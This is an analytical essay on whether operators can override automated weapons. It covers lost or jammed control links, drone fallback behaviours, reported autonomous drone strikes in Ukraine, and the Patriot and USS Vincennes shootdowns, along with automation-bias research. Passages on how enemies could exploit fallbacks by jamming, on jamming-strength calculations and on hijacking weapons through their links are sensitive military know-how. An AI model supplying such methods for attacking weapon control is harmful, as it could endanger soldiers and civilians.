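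Sharing data also requires a working network, and an enemy can jam its links too. The *Gettysburg* and the jets it fired on had both IFF and Link 16 equipment, and Shukla stresses that the accident took place in a networked force. The network was little help when the crew needed it most.

Most airliners broadcast their own position, which an inexpensive receiver can display. If the crew of the battery near Tehran had compared these broadcasts with their radar, they might have found that the radar track did not match the position of any airliner, which would have been a reason to check the alignment. But military aircraft often do not broadcast, jamming of satellite navigation can corrupt the positions, and an attacker could transmit a false one, so a broadcast is better treated as a reason to hold fire and check than as proof that an aircraft is harmless.

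Displays can help an operator judge how much to trust each track. A circle around a coasting symbol could grow with the time since the last reading, reaching a radius of 220 metres after 3 seconds for a target that might turn at 5 g. The display could also show when IFF last worked, so that the operator does not mistake a fault aboard the ship for an aircraft's failure to reply. Showing this would have addressed the *Gettysburg* crew's false belief.

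Too many warnings would weaken their effect, because a crew that sees eleven IFF faults a day might soon treat the alert as routine. An operator with only a few seconds may not have time to weigh a circle, a status light and a confidence score. A clear instruction prepared in advance would work better, such as holding fire on slow, descending contacts while IFF is down.

A display can show only the uncertainty that the software calculates. If a radar were misaligned but received strong echoes, the display would show a steady track inside a small uncertainty circle, and both would be many kilometres from the real aircraft. To find that error, the crew would have to check the radar against something outside the weapon, such as a landmark in a known direction, before the first target appears.

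## What happens when the link to the operator is lost

A clear display is of little use if the operator's orders cannot reach the weapon. On a ship, those orders travel mostly by cable. Interceptor drones, remote gun turrets and attack drones may be kilometres from the people supervising them, and a radio link usually carries both the operator's view and orders. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut that link. Most drones then crash or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

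### Delay and partial loss

A remote operator sees events late, and the operator's orders also arrive late:

time left to decide = veto window − picture delay − order delay

A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second in each direction. This delays the operator's response by about half a second, plus the time the equipment needs to process the video. A direct radio link is faster but doesn't remove the processing delay.

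A half-second delay can matter just before impact, though it hardly matters while an attack drone is minutes away. If an interceptor flying at 125 metres a second meets an attack drone head-on at 50 metres a second, they close at 175 metres a second. With a total delay of one second, the operator has to decide to abort while the two are still at least 175 metres apart.

Delay also makes retargeting less accurate. An object crossing the view at 50 metres a second is 25 metres from where a half-second-old picture shows it. Designers can avoid this error by letting the operator select a track instead of a point on the screen, because the weapon's software has a more recent position for it.

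A link can also fail in only one direction. Live video needs far more data than an order to stop, so a weak link may drop the video but still deliver the order. The operator can then stop a gun but cannot sensibly retarget it. A jammer close to the weapon can block incoming orders while the weapon's video still reaches the operator, who may see a mistake but be unable to stop it.

Repeating an order helps if the link is poor but not lost. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of getting through and the console sends the order ten times in a second, the chance that at least one arrives is 89 per cent. This assumes the attempts fail independently, but a continuous jammer could block all ten.

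A weapon can detect a complete loss of the link by checking for a regular signal from the console and treating the link as lost if none arrives for a set time. If that time is very short, a drone passing behind a building may trigger the fallback behaviour. If it is three seconds, a gun firing 10 rounds a second can fire 30 rounds before it registers the loss.

| Override | One second of delay | Partial loss | Full loss |
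|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, if the weapon needs approval | Approved shots come a second later | Some approvals do not arrive, so the weapon holds fire | No shot |
| Veto, in automatic mode | The window is a second shorter | Some vetoes do not arrive | The weapon fires unless its fallback prevents it |
| Stop | A gun firing 10 rounds a second fires 10 more | Repeated orders may get through | Only the fallback can stop the gun |
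| In-flight abort | The last chance comes a second earlier | Repeated orders may get through | Only the fallback can end the attack |
| Retargeting | The operator may point at an old position | Impossible without a usable picture or track | Impossible |

### Five fallback behaviours

A weapon's fallback behaviour is what its designers programmed it to do when it loses the link to its operator. An enemy who knows the fallback can trigger it by jamming the link.

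| Fallback | What it protects | What it risks | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | Friendly forces and bystanders | Whatever the weapon was defending | Jam the gun, then attack |
| Return | The drone, and people near the target | The crew at the landing site | Turn drones back, or follow them to their base |
| Self-destruct | The drone's technology from capture | People under the explosion and debris | Destroy many drones with one jammer |
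| Continue to the last approved target | The attack a person has already approved | People who have since come near the target | Jam the link after the operator has approved a decoy |
| Search for new targets | The mission, even without a chosen target | Anyone the software mistakes for a target | Display decoys, or jam the drone while it is over its own side |

If a fixed turret is set to cease fire when it loses its link to the operator, a cable connection can make those stoppages less frequent. Radio jamming does not affect a cable, though shelling can cut it. Some drones in Ukraine also trail a thin optical fibre that carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. The fibre keeps the operator in control during jamming, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

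To return after losing its link, a drone must know where it is. An enemy who jams the radio link may also jam satellite navigation, leaving the drone unable to find its way back. Even if the drone does return, its crew has to deal with an armed aircraft that no longer responds to orders.

Having an interceptor destroy itself when it loses its link is riskier over a town than over the sea. It also makes interceptors vulnerable to brief jamming. If every interceptor in the air uses the same link and destroys itself after three seconds without a signal, jamming that lasts slightly longer could destroy them all.

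The danger of continuing to an approved target depends on how quickly the scene changes. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres in 20 seconds, enough to reach a vehicle that stood alone when the operator approved the attack. An attack drone over open fields is likely to remain a valid target for that time, so this fallback suits interceptors better than weapons aimed at streets.

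Searching for a new target exposes many more people to a possible mistake. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and scans a strip 100 metres wide covers 0.9 square kilometres in ten minutes. If that area contains 200 people and vehicles that are not targets, and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for targets, it will make two such mistakes on average. A boundary around the search area can reduce the danger if the drone navigates accurately.

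A designer can combine these behaviours. For example, a drone could continue if its camera already has a firm lock on an approved target and otherwise turn back.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer beside the target is most effective in the last part of a drone's flight. As the drone approaches, the jamming grows stronger and the operator's signal grows weaker:

jamming strength ÷ control strength = (jammer power ÷ operator's transmitter power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

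Suppose the operator and the jammer are 5 kilometres apart and transmit with equal power through similar antennas. Halfway between them, the drone receives both signals at the same strength. At 500 metres from the jammer, the jamming is 81 times stronger than the operator's signal. A drone flying at 25 metres a second is then still 20 seconds away, and its operator gets the best view of the target during those 20 seconds.

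Frequency hopping and directional antennas help a link withstand jamming, but a drone with a camera and a small computer can finish an attack without any link. If jamming cuts the link to 80 out of 100 drones before impact and those 80 must turn back, only 20 can attack. If software can instead guide 70 per cent of the 80 to the targets their operators chose, there are 56 more attacks, or 76 in total, so a commander has a reason to prefer drones that continue without a link.

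An enemy can respond by jamming the drone before its operator has found a target. Software that only tracks a target the operator has already chosen is then useless, so designers have a reason to let the drone search for targets itself. If the drone can do that reliably, it no longer needs an antenna. The Ukrainian technology outlet dev.ua notes that drones without an antenna leave defenders no control channel to intercept or suppress.

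Removing the antenna also makes a drone harder to detect. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that drone detectors no longer protect against such drones, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. Designers may therefore remove the link even where jamming is weak, leaving operators no way to abort.

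### Holding a target or choosing one

Drones in Ukraine commonly fall back on autonomous terminal guidance. An operator chooses a target, and the drone's software keeps it in the camera's view and steers towards it if the link fails. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reports that both countries were increasingly focusing on machine vision by mid-2023. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, until recently, machine vision was used on a large scale only for the final approach to a target an operator had chosen.

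A drone that chooses its own target may carry similar hardware. The difference is whether a person has seen and approved the object before the attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. This and Meduza's account can both be true if such drones exist but are not yet widely used.

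Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the Ukrainian government's rule as requiring a person to identify and confirm the target. This is more plausible than the account in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which describes the rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, such a ban would also rule out terminal guidance. The Главком report also quotes Major Danylo Polozhukho, an officer in a drone unit, as saying that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

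Manufacturers describe similar limits, though their statements are harder to check. Iryna Terekh, head of the drone and missile maker Fire Point, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the company uses camera images to correct a weapon's course near the target. She said its system could recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication, but that a person still had to be involved. She did not explain how that person would intervene without a link, so she may have meant approval before the link fails.

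An analyst interviewed by UNN said that footage of long-range Ukrainian strikes regularly shows AI selecting and recognising targets. But such footage cannot establish whether an operator or the drone's software chose the target, because the drone looks the same from outside in either case. Another expert warned that a drone searching for targets could threaten friendly forces or civilians after a navigation error during a 200-kilometre flight.

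Plans for interceptors raise the same question about how much a person approves. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* describes ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptors that the Ukrainian company Aero Center was developing in 2026. The interceptors are meant to launch automatically and fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour (125 metres a second), with two people running the whole battery and an operator giving the final command. These figures are the maker's plans, not combat results. If all 64 flew at once, two operators split the targets equally and each confirmation took five seconds, the last target on each operator's list would wait 160 seconds, long enough for an interceptor to fly 20 kilometres.

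### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published the first of two widely repeated reports of drones attacking without a link to an operator. The attack it described took place two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the founder of Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy.

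According to an account in Главком, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to a mode called "Terminator" and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Nobody recorded the attack. The later inspection could show that soldiers had died there, but in an area of heavy fighting it could not easily prove that these drones had killed them. It also could not rule out that the drones had attacked something else and missed. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test.

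Kokhanovskyi's role in the test is also unclear, since РБК-Україна reports that Aero Center had no connection with it. His industry stands to gain if Ukraine relaxes its rules, and he said that officials were discussing this with defence companies. But he called the test a single experiment, which is a more modest claim than a salesman would usually make. The story is technically plausible, but its only source is a person with an interest in the matter.

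Some retellings also change what happened to the link. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as "cut off" from it, which could suggest that jamming forced them to act alone. In Главком's account, the switch to acting alone was planned. The test is therefore weak evidence of a weapon designed to search without supervision, rather than one that does so only when its link fails.

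### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second report is better supported. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) cites the regional emergency service's count that day of two dead and nine injured. Later reports give three dead.

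The claim that the drone chose its own target comes from a New York Times investigation published in August, whose sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Several observations support the claim, but they do not all show the same thing.

| Reported observation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | No operator could intervene by radio | How the drone found its target |
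| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | The drones sent no video by radio | Whether they followed fixed routes |
| Terrain images in the computer | The drone could navigate by camera | Whether it could choose a target |
| Code listing kinds of target | The software could select an object | Whether it had done so before the explosion |

The code is the most important evidence, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could explain the other three observations. Nvidia confirmed that photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. This identifies the hardware but does not show what the software did.

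It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza notes that the investigation's photographs do not show that drone's wreckage. Reporters saw and photographed two other drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the computers were in the wreckage of other drones, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators also recovered modules from the attack itself.

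An earlier discovery makes the account more credible. UNIAN's *Плохой знак* reports that on 1 July, five days before the deaths, Beskrestnov described a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer, with no control antenna. Investigators therefore did not invent the design to explain the deaths. But Beskrestnov too worked for the Ukrainian government, and no outsider has published an analysis of the code.

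According to the New York Times account, people chose the petrol station, and the software was meant to choose an object there, such as a propane tank. On the way, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths therefore seems to be that the drone failed to avoid a building, not that it misidentified a target. An operator with a working link might have steered around the building, though someone who had chosen to attack a petrol station might not have tried to spare anyone.

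Probably nobody could intervene after launch. Onboard target selection is plausible, but the evidence does not establish that the software had selected a target when the drone crashed. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. An earlier CSIS paper she co-wrote states that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish on board a drone, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

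Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces had also tested a system that selects its own targets, in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the tests. Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence of Ukrainian testing than Kokhanovskyi's story, because Fedorov was describing his own government's programme.

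### Should a link be compulsory?

One argument for requiring a link is that an operator can still abort if a problem appears after launch. A child may run towards the target, or a second camera angle may show that a supposed military truck is a bus. The link can also send video and a record of orders somewhere the explosion cannot destroy them. Small Wars Journal argues that attacks without a link are harder to investigate and easier to deny.

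If a defensive weapon stops when its control link is jammed, an attacker can disable it by jamming it first. This is a serious problem for a remote gun with no cable and no crew nearby, but less so for interceptors that fly near their operators. A jammer 50 kilometres from an interceptor needs 100 times the power of an operator 5 kilometres away to match the control signal, assuming similar antennas. An attack drone becomes easier to jam as it flies towards an enemy's jammer and away from its operator.

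Attackers can disrupt the link to the operator by putting jammers on their drones. When an interceptor is 100 metres from such a drone and 5 kilometres from its operator, the jamming it receives is 2,500 times stronger than the control signal if both transmitters have equal power. An interceptor that needed the link until impact would then lose it shortly before reaching the drone. Requiring the link only until a person has approved the target would let the interceptor finish the attack. US policy made a similar distinction in 2012 for some weapons on uncrewed platforms.

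That compromise does not help a gun that has to defend against several fast missiles after losing its link. Its crew could authorise it beforehand to switch to automatic mode for a few minutes and fire only at fast, low objects heading towards it. But an enemy could then choose when the gun became automatic, such as by jamming the link as friendly jets returned. A cable, or a crew member close enough to switch the gun off by hand, would be safer.

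The objection is weak for attack drones searching a town, because if one turns back, the attacker loses an opportunity but no ship or base goes undefended. Commanders may still be tempted to let the drone continue out of military necessity, but they would be doing so to win a battle rather than to survive the next few seconds.

An attacker could also hijack a weapon through its link. Scharre warned in Defense One that this could be easier in one respect with a more autonomous weapon, because the attacker would need only to change its general instructions, not fly it by hand. Designers could limit the danger by making the weapon accept only an authenticated stop order after launch. A hijacker could then stop an attack but not redirect it, although the legitimate operator could not retarget the weapon either.

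## How reliably operators override automatic weapons

An operator with a working link and a stop button still has to notice that an attack would be a mistake. In the three accidents below, crews had the controls to prevent the attack and at least some time to use them, but didn't because they believed a missile or an enemy aircraft was heading towards their own side.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

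The US Army's Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's approval for each attack, and an automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, also reports that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly jets fly. Many friendly jets fly at the heights Patriot defends.

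According to a class presentation published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one officer in a Patriot crew identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. The engage and override buttons are in front of the operator, and the display shows friendly tracks in green, unknown in amber and hostile in red.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight towards the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query,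 received no reply and fired, in line with its rules for self-defence.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer an identification query. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending jet met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was likely to use.

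The crew had about one minute to decide, three times as long as the slowest decision the *Carney*'s commander recalled. Even if the crew had not recognised the aircraft as a Tornado, the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

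Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. FlightGlobal also gives under a minute and adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, gives three minutes, but counts from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, but in a passage about ballistic missiles. The British inquiry's figure is more convincing because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

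The crew also lacked a second source of information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with more information, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The pilots could follow the procedures for flying without IFF only if they knew theirs had failed.

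US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the IFF fault as only one of eight contributory factors. Its longer list is more useful for judging override, because a silent transponder helps explain the software's mistake but not why the crew failed to question it.

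### The F/A-18 over Iraq

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before a Patriot fired. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This safeguard failed on 2 April 2003. According to Hawley, the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

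The standby setting had blocked every launch, as the Fire Inhibit Switch does on Aegis ships. But once a launcher left standby, nobody had to make a separate decision to fire, so an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to attack.

Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

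The two accounts disagree about whether the track came from a real object and whether the officer intended to fire. Hawley's account explains more, because Central Command did not say how operators could have confused a jet with a much faster missile. He also studied the investigators' reports and spoke to some of the people who wrote them. Whichever account is right, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because two radars of the same type running the same software can make the same mistake.

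If Hawley is right, the track did not come from the friendly jet, so the crew could not have recognised it as one and would have had to realise that nothing was there. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers this hindsight. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

There had been earlier warnings. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that friendly aircraft had shown up on Patriot radars as enemy missiles, and that operators were not alerted to similar problems in a Patriot unit in Jordan.

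### What Hawley and the Defense Science Board found

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. Those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of engagements, but the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so they affected only about one sortie in 20,000. An operator about to fire should worry about the 18 per cent figure, even though the risk to a pilot on any one sortie was low.

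The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it criticised the system's operating method, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, even though friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties in the war for every enemy missile. It recommended more operator control. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because the links for sharing and matching tracks with other air defence systems were inadequate.

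Hawley's investigation began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiries' documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. The team found that designers had automated the tasks they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether people could do them.

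Operational tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had cut crew training and staffed the system with less experienced soldiers. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

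Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned the Army of these problems in 1992, so he has some reason to present the accidents as predictable. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the crews' trust in the software.

### Iran Air flight 655

Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a wrong classification, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread data that were largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the crew shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

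A crew member received one military IFF code and identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator's IFF equipment did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so it would have kept querying the area around the airport until someone changed the range by hand.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's sensors collected accurate data. The airliner climbed steadily and sent only a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, William Rogers, that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship.

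A reassigned track number may explain part of this mistake. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, the *Vincennes* had been following the airliner as track 4474, while the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had numbered it 4131. When the system matched the two tracks, the airliner became 4131, and the computer gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, a crew member correctly replied that it was descending at 450 knots, but that track was now the Navy jet and not the airliner.

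The 1988 inquiry offered a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming may reject information that does not fit. The crew member who kept reporting a descent had a readout that would have shown a climb. The officer advising Rogers did not check the readout on his own console either. The expectation of an attack could explain why nobody corrected the false report, which may have originated with the track number.

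Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have changed the decision. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide.

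David Carlson, the captain of the nearby *Sides*, interpreted the same track correctly. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and gave off no signals typical of an F-14, and that it did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its crew, with better radar, knew more than he did.

### Vigilance, trust and skill

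Laboratory experiments show that crews can fail in this way without being unusually careless. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and report occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

Automation can make people less likely to notice a problem. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 per cent of the events they had to catch. Students with an aid responded to 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to alert them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

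Operators seem to miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is steady. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two other tasks while software watched for engine faults. Participants caught about 33 per cent of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. An operator who has seen a weapon classify targets correctly for months resembles the participants whose software had constant reliability.

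People also abandon correct judgements. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked about 560 people to remember whether briefly shown aerial images contained enemies or allies. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their choice in well over half the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

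An operator who distrusts the software may stop it from firing at a real missile. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for both over-trust and under-trust with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some could then change their answer after a suggestion from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to the software could therefore leave a new operator more trusting than no introduction.

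A study of doctors also suggests that brief training may not stop people from relying on faulty automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI work through a set of cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received correct advice scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in half of their cases scored about 73 per cent, although they had far longer to think than a weapon's operator does.

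None of these experiments measures how often a trained crew would stop a real weapon. Soldiers have more training than students and more reason to concentrate. But errors were much more frequent in the experiments than they would be on a real watch, which probably made them easier to catch.

Automation can also erode the skills an operator needs to take over. Hawley reports that people who rarely control a system by hand are slower to notice problems and slower to act. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls have the same problem. Loss of skill matters more for retargeting than for a veto, because a veto requires only doubt. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which people most need these skills are the hardest to reproduce.

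### Estimating the chance that an override works

A rough estimate combines the conditions that every override depends on:

chance of success = chance of seeing the error × chance of deciding in time × chance the order arrives × chance the weapon obeys

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, because the steps affect one another. For example, an operator who notices an error only at the last moment is less likely to decide in time. The values below are illustrative.

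| Step | Clear conditions | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sees the error | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Operator decides in time | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Order reaches the weapon | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Weapon obeys | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Override works | 81% | 6% |

If the software wrongly selects 100 friendly aircraft, operators fail to stop about 19 of the attacks in clear conditions and 94 under jamming. The stop button works equally well in both cases, so testing the button alone would not reveal this difference.

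If jamming affects a fifth of engagements, the average success rate is about 66 per cent, which describes neither engagements with jamming nor those without it. The average also depends on how often the enemy jams. If jamming affects half of engagements, the average falls to about 43 per cent, even though the weapon and its crew are the same.

The estimated 0.98 probability that an operator sees the error may be far too high. If operators caught only 59 per cent of errors, as the students with an automated aid did, the overall chance of a successful override in clear conditions would be about 49 per cent. If they caught 33 per cent, it would be about 27 per cent. The three accidents cannot provide a better estimate, because successful overrides do not lead to inquiries and rarely become public.

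If a cable raises the chance that an order arrives under jamming from 30 to 98 per cent, the overall chance of a successful override rises only from 6 to 19 per cent. In most cases the override still fails because the operator has not seen the error or cannot decide in time.

Adding a second operator helps only if that person has different information. If two operators each have a 60 per cent chance of seeing an error, independently of each other, at least one sees it 84 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same faulty display, the figure may stay close to 60 per cent. The captain of the *Sides* had a separate radar and crew, so his opinion would have been worth more than another person's at the *Vincennes*'s consoles.

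### Wrong vetoes

Any measure of how reliably operators override a weapon has to count both the mistaken attacks they fail to veto and the attacks on real missiles that they veto. An operator who vetoed every attack would prevent every mistaken one, but the weapon would no longer stop real missiles.

Suppose an operator in clear conditions stops 81 per cent of attacks on friendly jets but also vetoes 5 per cent of attacks on real missiles. If the software targets 90 missiles and 10 jets, the operator saves about eight jets and lets four or five missiles through. If it targets 10 missiles and 90 jets, the operator saves about 73 jets and lets through half a missile on average.

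The earlier comparison of default settings assumed 37 deaths for a missed missile and two for a downed jet. With those numbers, the veto saves lives overall only when missiles make up less than about 47 per cent of the selected objects. If the aircraft is an airliner with 200 people aboard, that threshold rises to almost 99 per cent. These figures assume that the weapon always hits and that nothing else stops the missile.

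Accidents can lead a force to block engagements that should go ahead. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. The order did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

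Hawley supports a high level of automation against many ballistic missiles at once, because operators who supervise the software closely and do not trust it enough may hold it back until they are overwhelmed. He objects to using the same mode when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

### What tests can show

Suppose testers try an override 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, they would still see 300 successes about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

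The result applies only to the conditions tested. If 60 of the 300 trials included jamming, the test shows only that the failure rate under jamming is below about 5 per cent. Without any such trials, the test provides no evidence about how reliably the override works under jamming. US policy requires realistic testing, but no test can cover every combination of weather, jamming, faults and friendly traffic.

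An operator's vigilance is harder to test 300 times than a switch. Vane describes a day of boredom for each minute of panic, and at that rate 300 realistic trials would take 300 days. Testers can save time by presenting an error every few minutes, but the operator will then expect errors. The trials may also not be independent. If ten crews from the same school complete 30 trials each, a gap in the school's training can affect all 300.

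Poorly prepared operators can weaken a test, as happened with Patriot. Hawley reports that crews had not reached the required standard before a 2006 trial of software written partly to prevent further friendly fire. Mistaken attacks like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", but those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems. Hawley adds that testers treated operators' performance as secondary and something questionnaires could cover, although operators who do not understand a new function may not know what they are missing.

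Later tests suggest the problem persisted. In 2010 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Training and better displays

After 2003 the Army added situations like the two accidents to its training and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But he reports that training did not get much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He recommends replacing repeated drills with difficult cases that make crews think. The engine-fault experiment supports this, since people watched the software more closely when its reliability varied.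 Instructors can make a simulator unreliable on purpose, but planting false tracks on a live weapon would be dangerous.

Better displays might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

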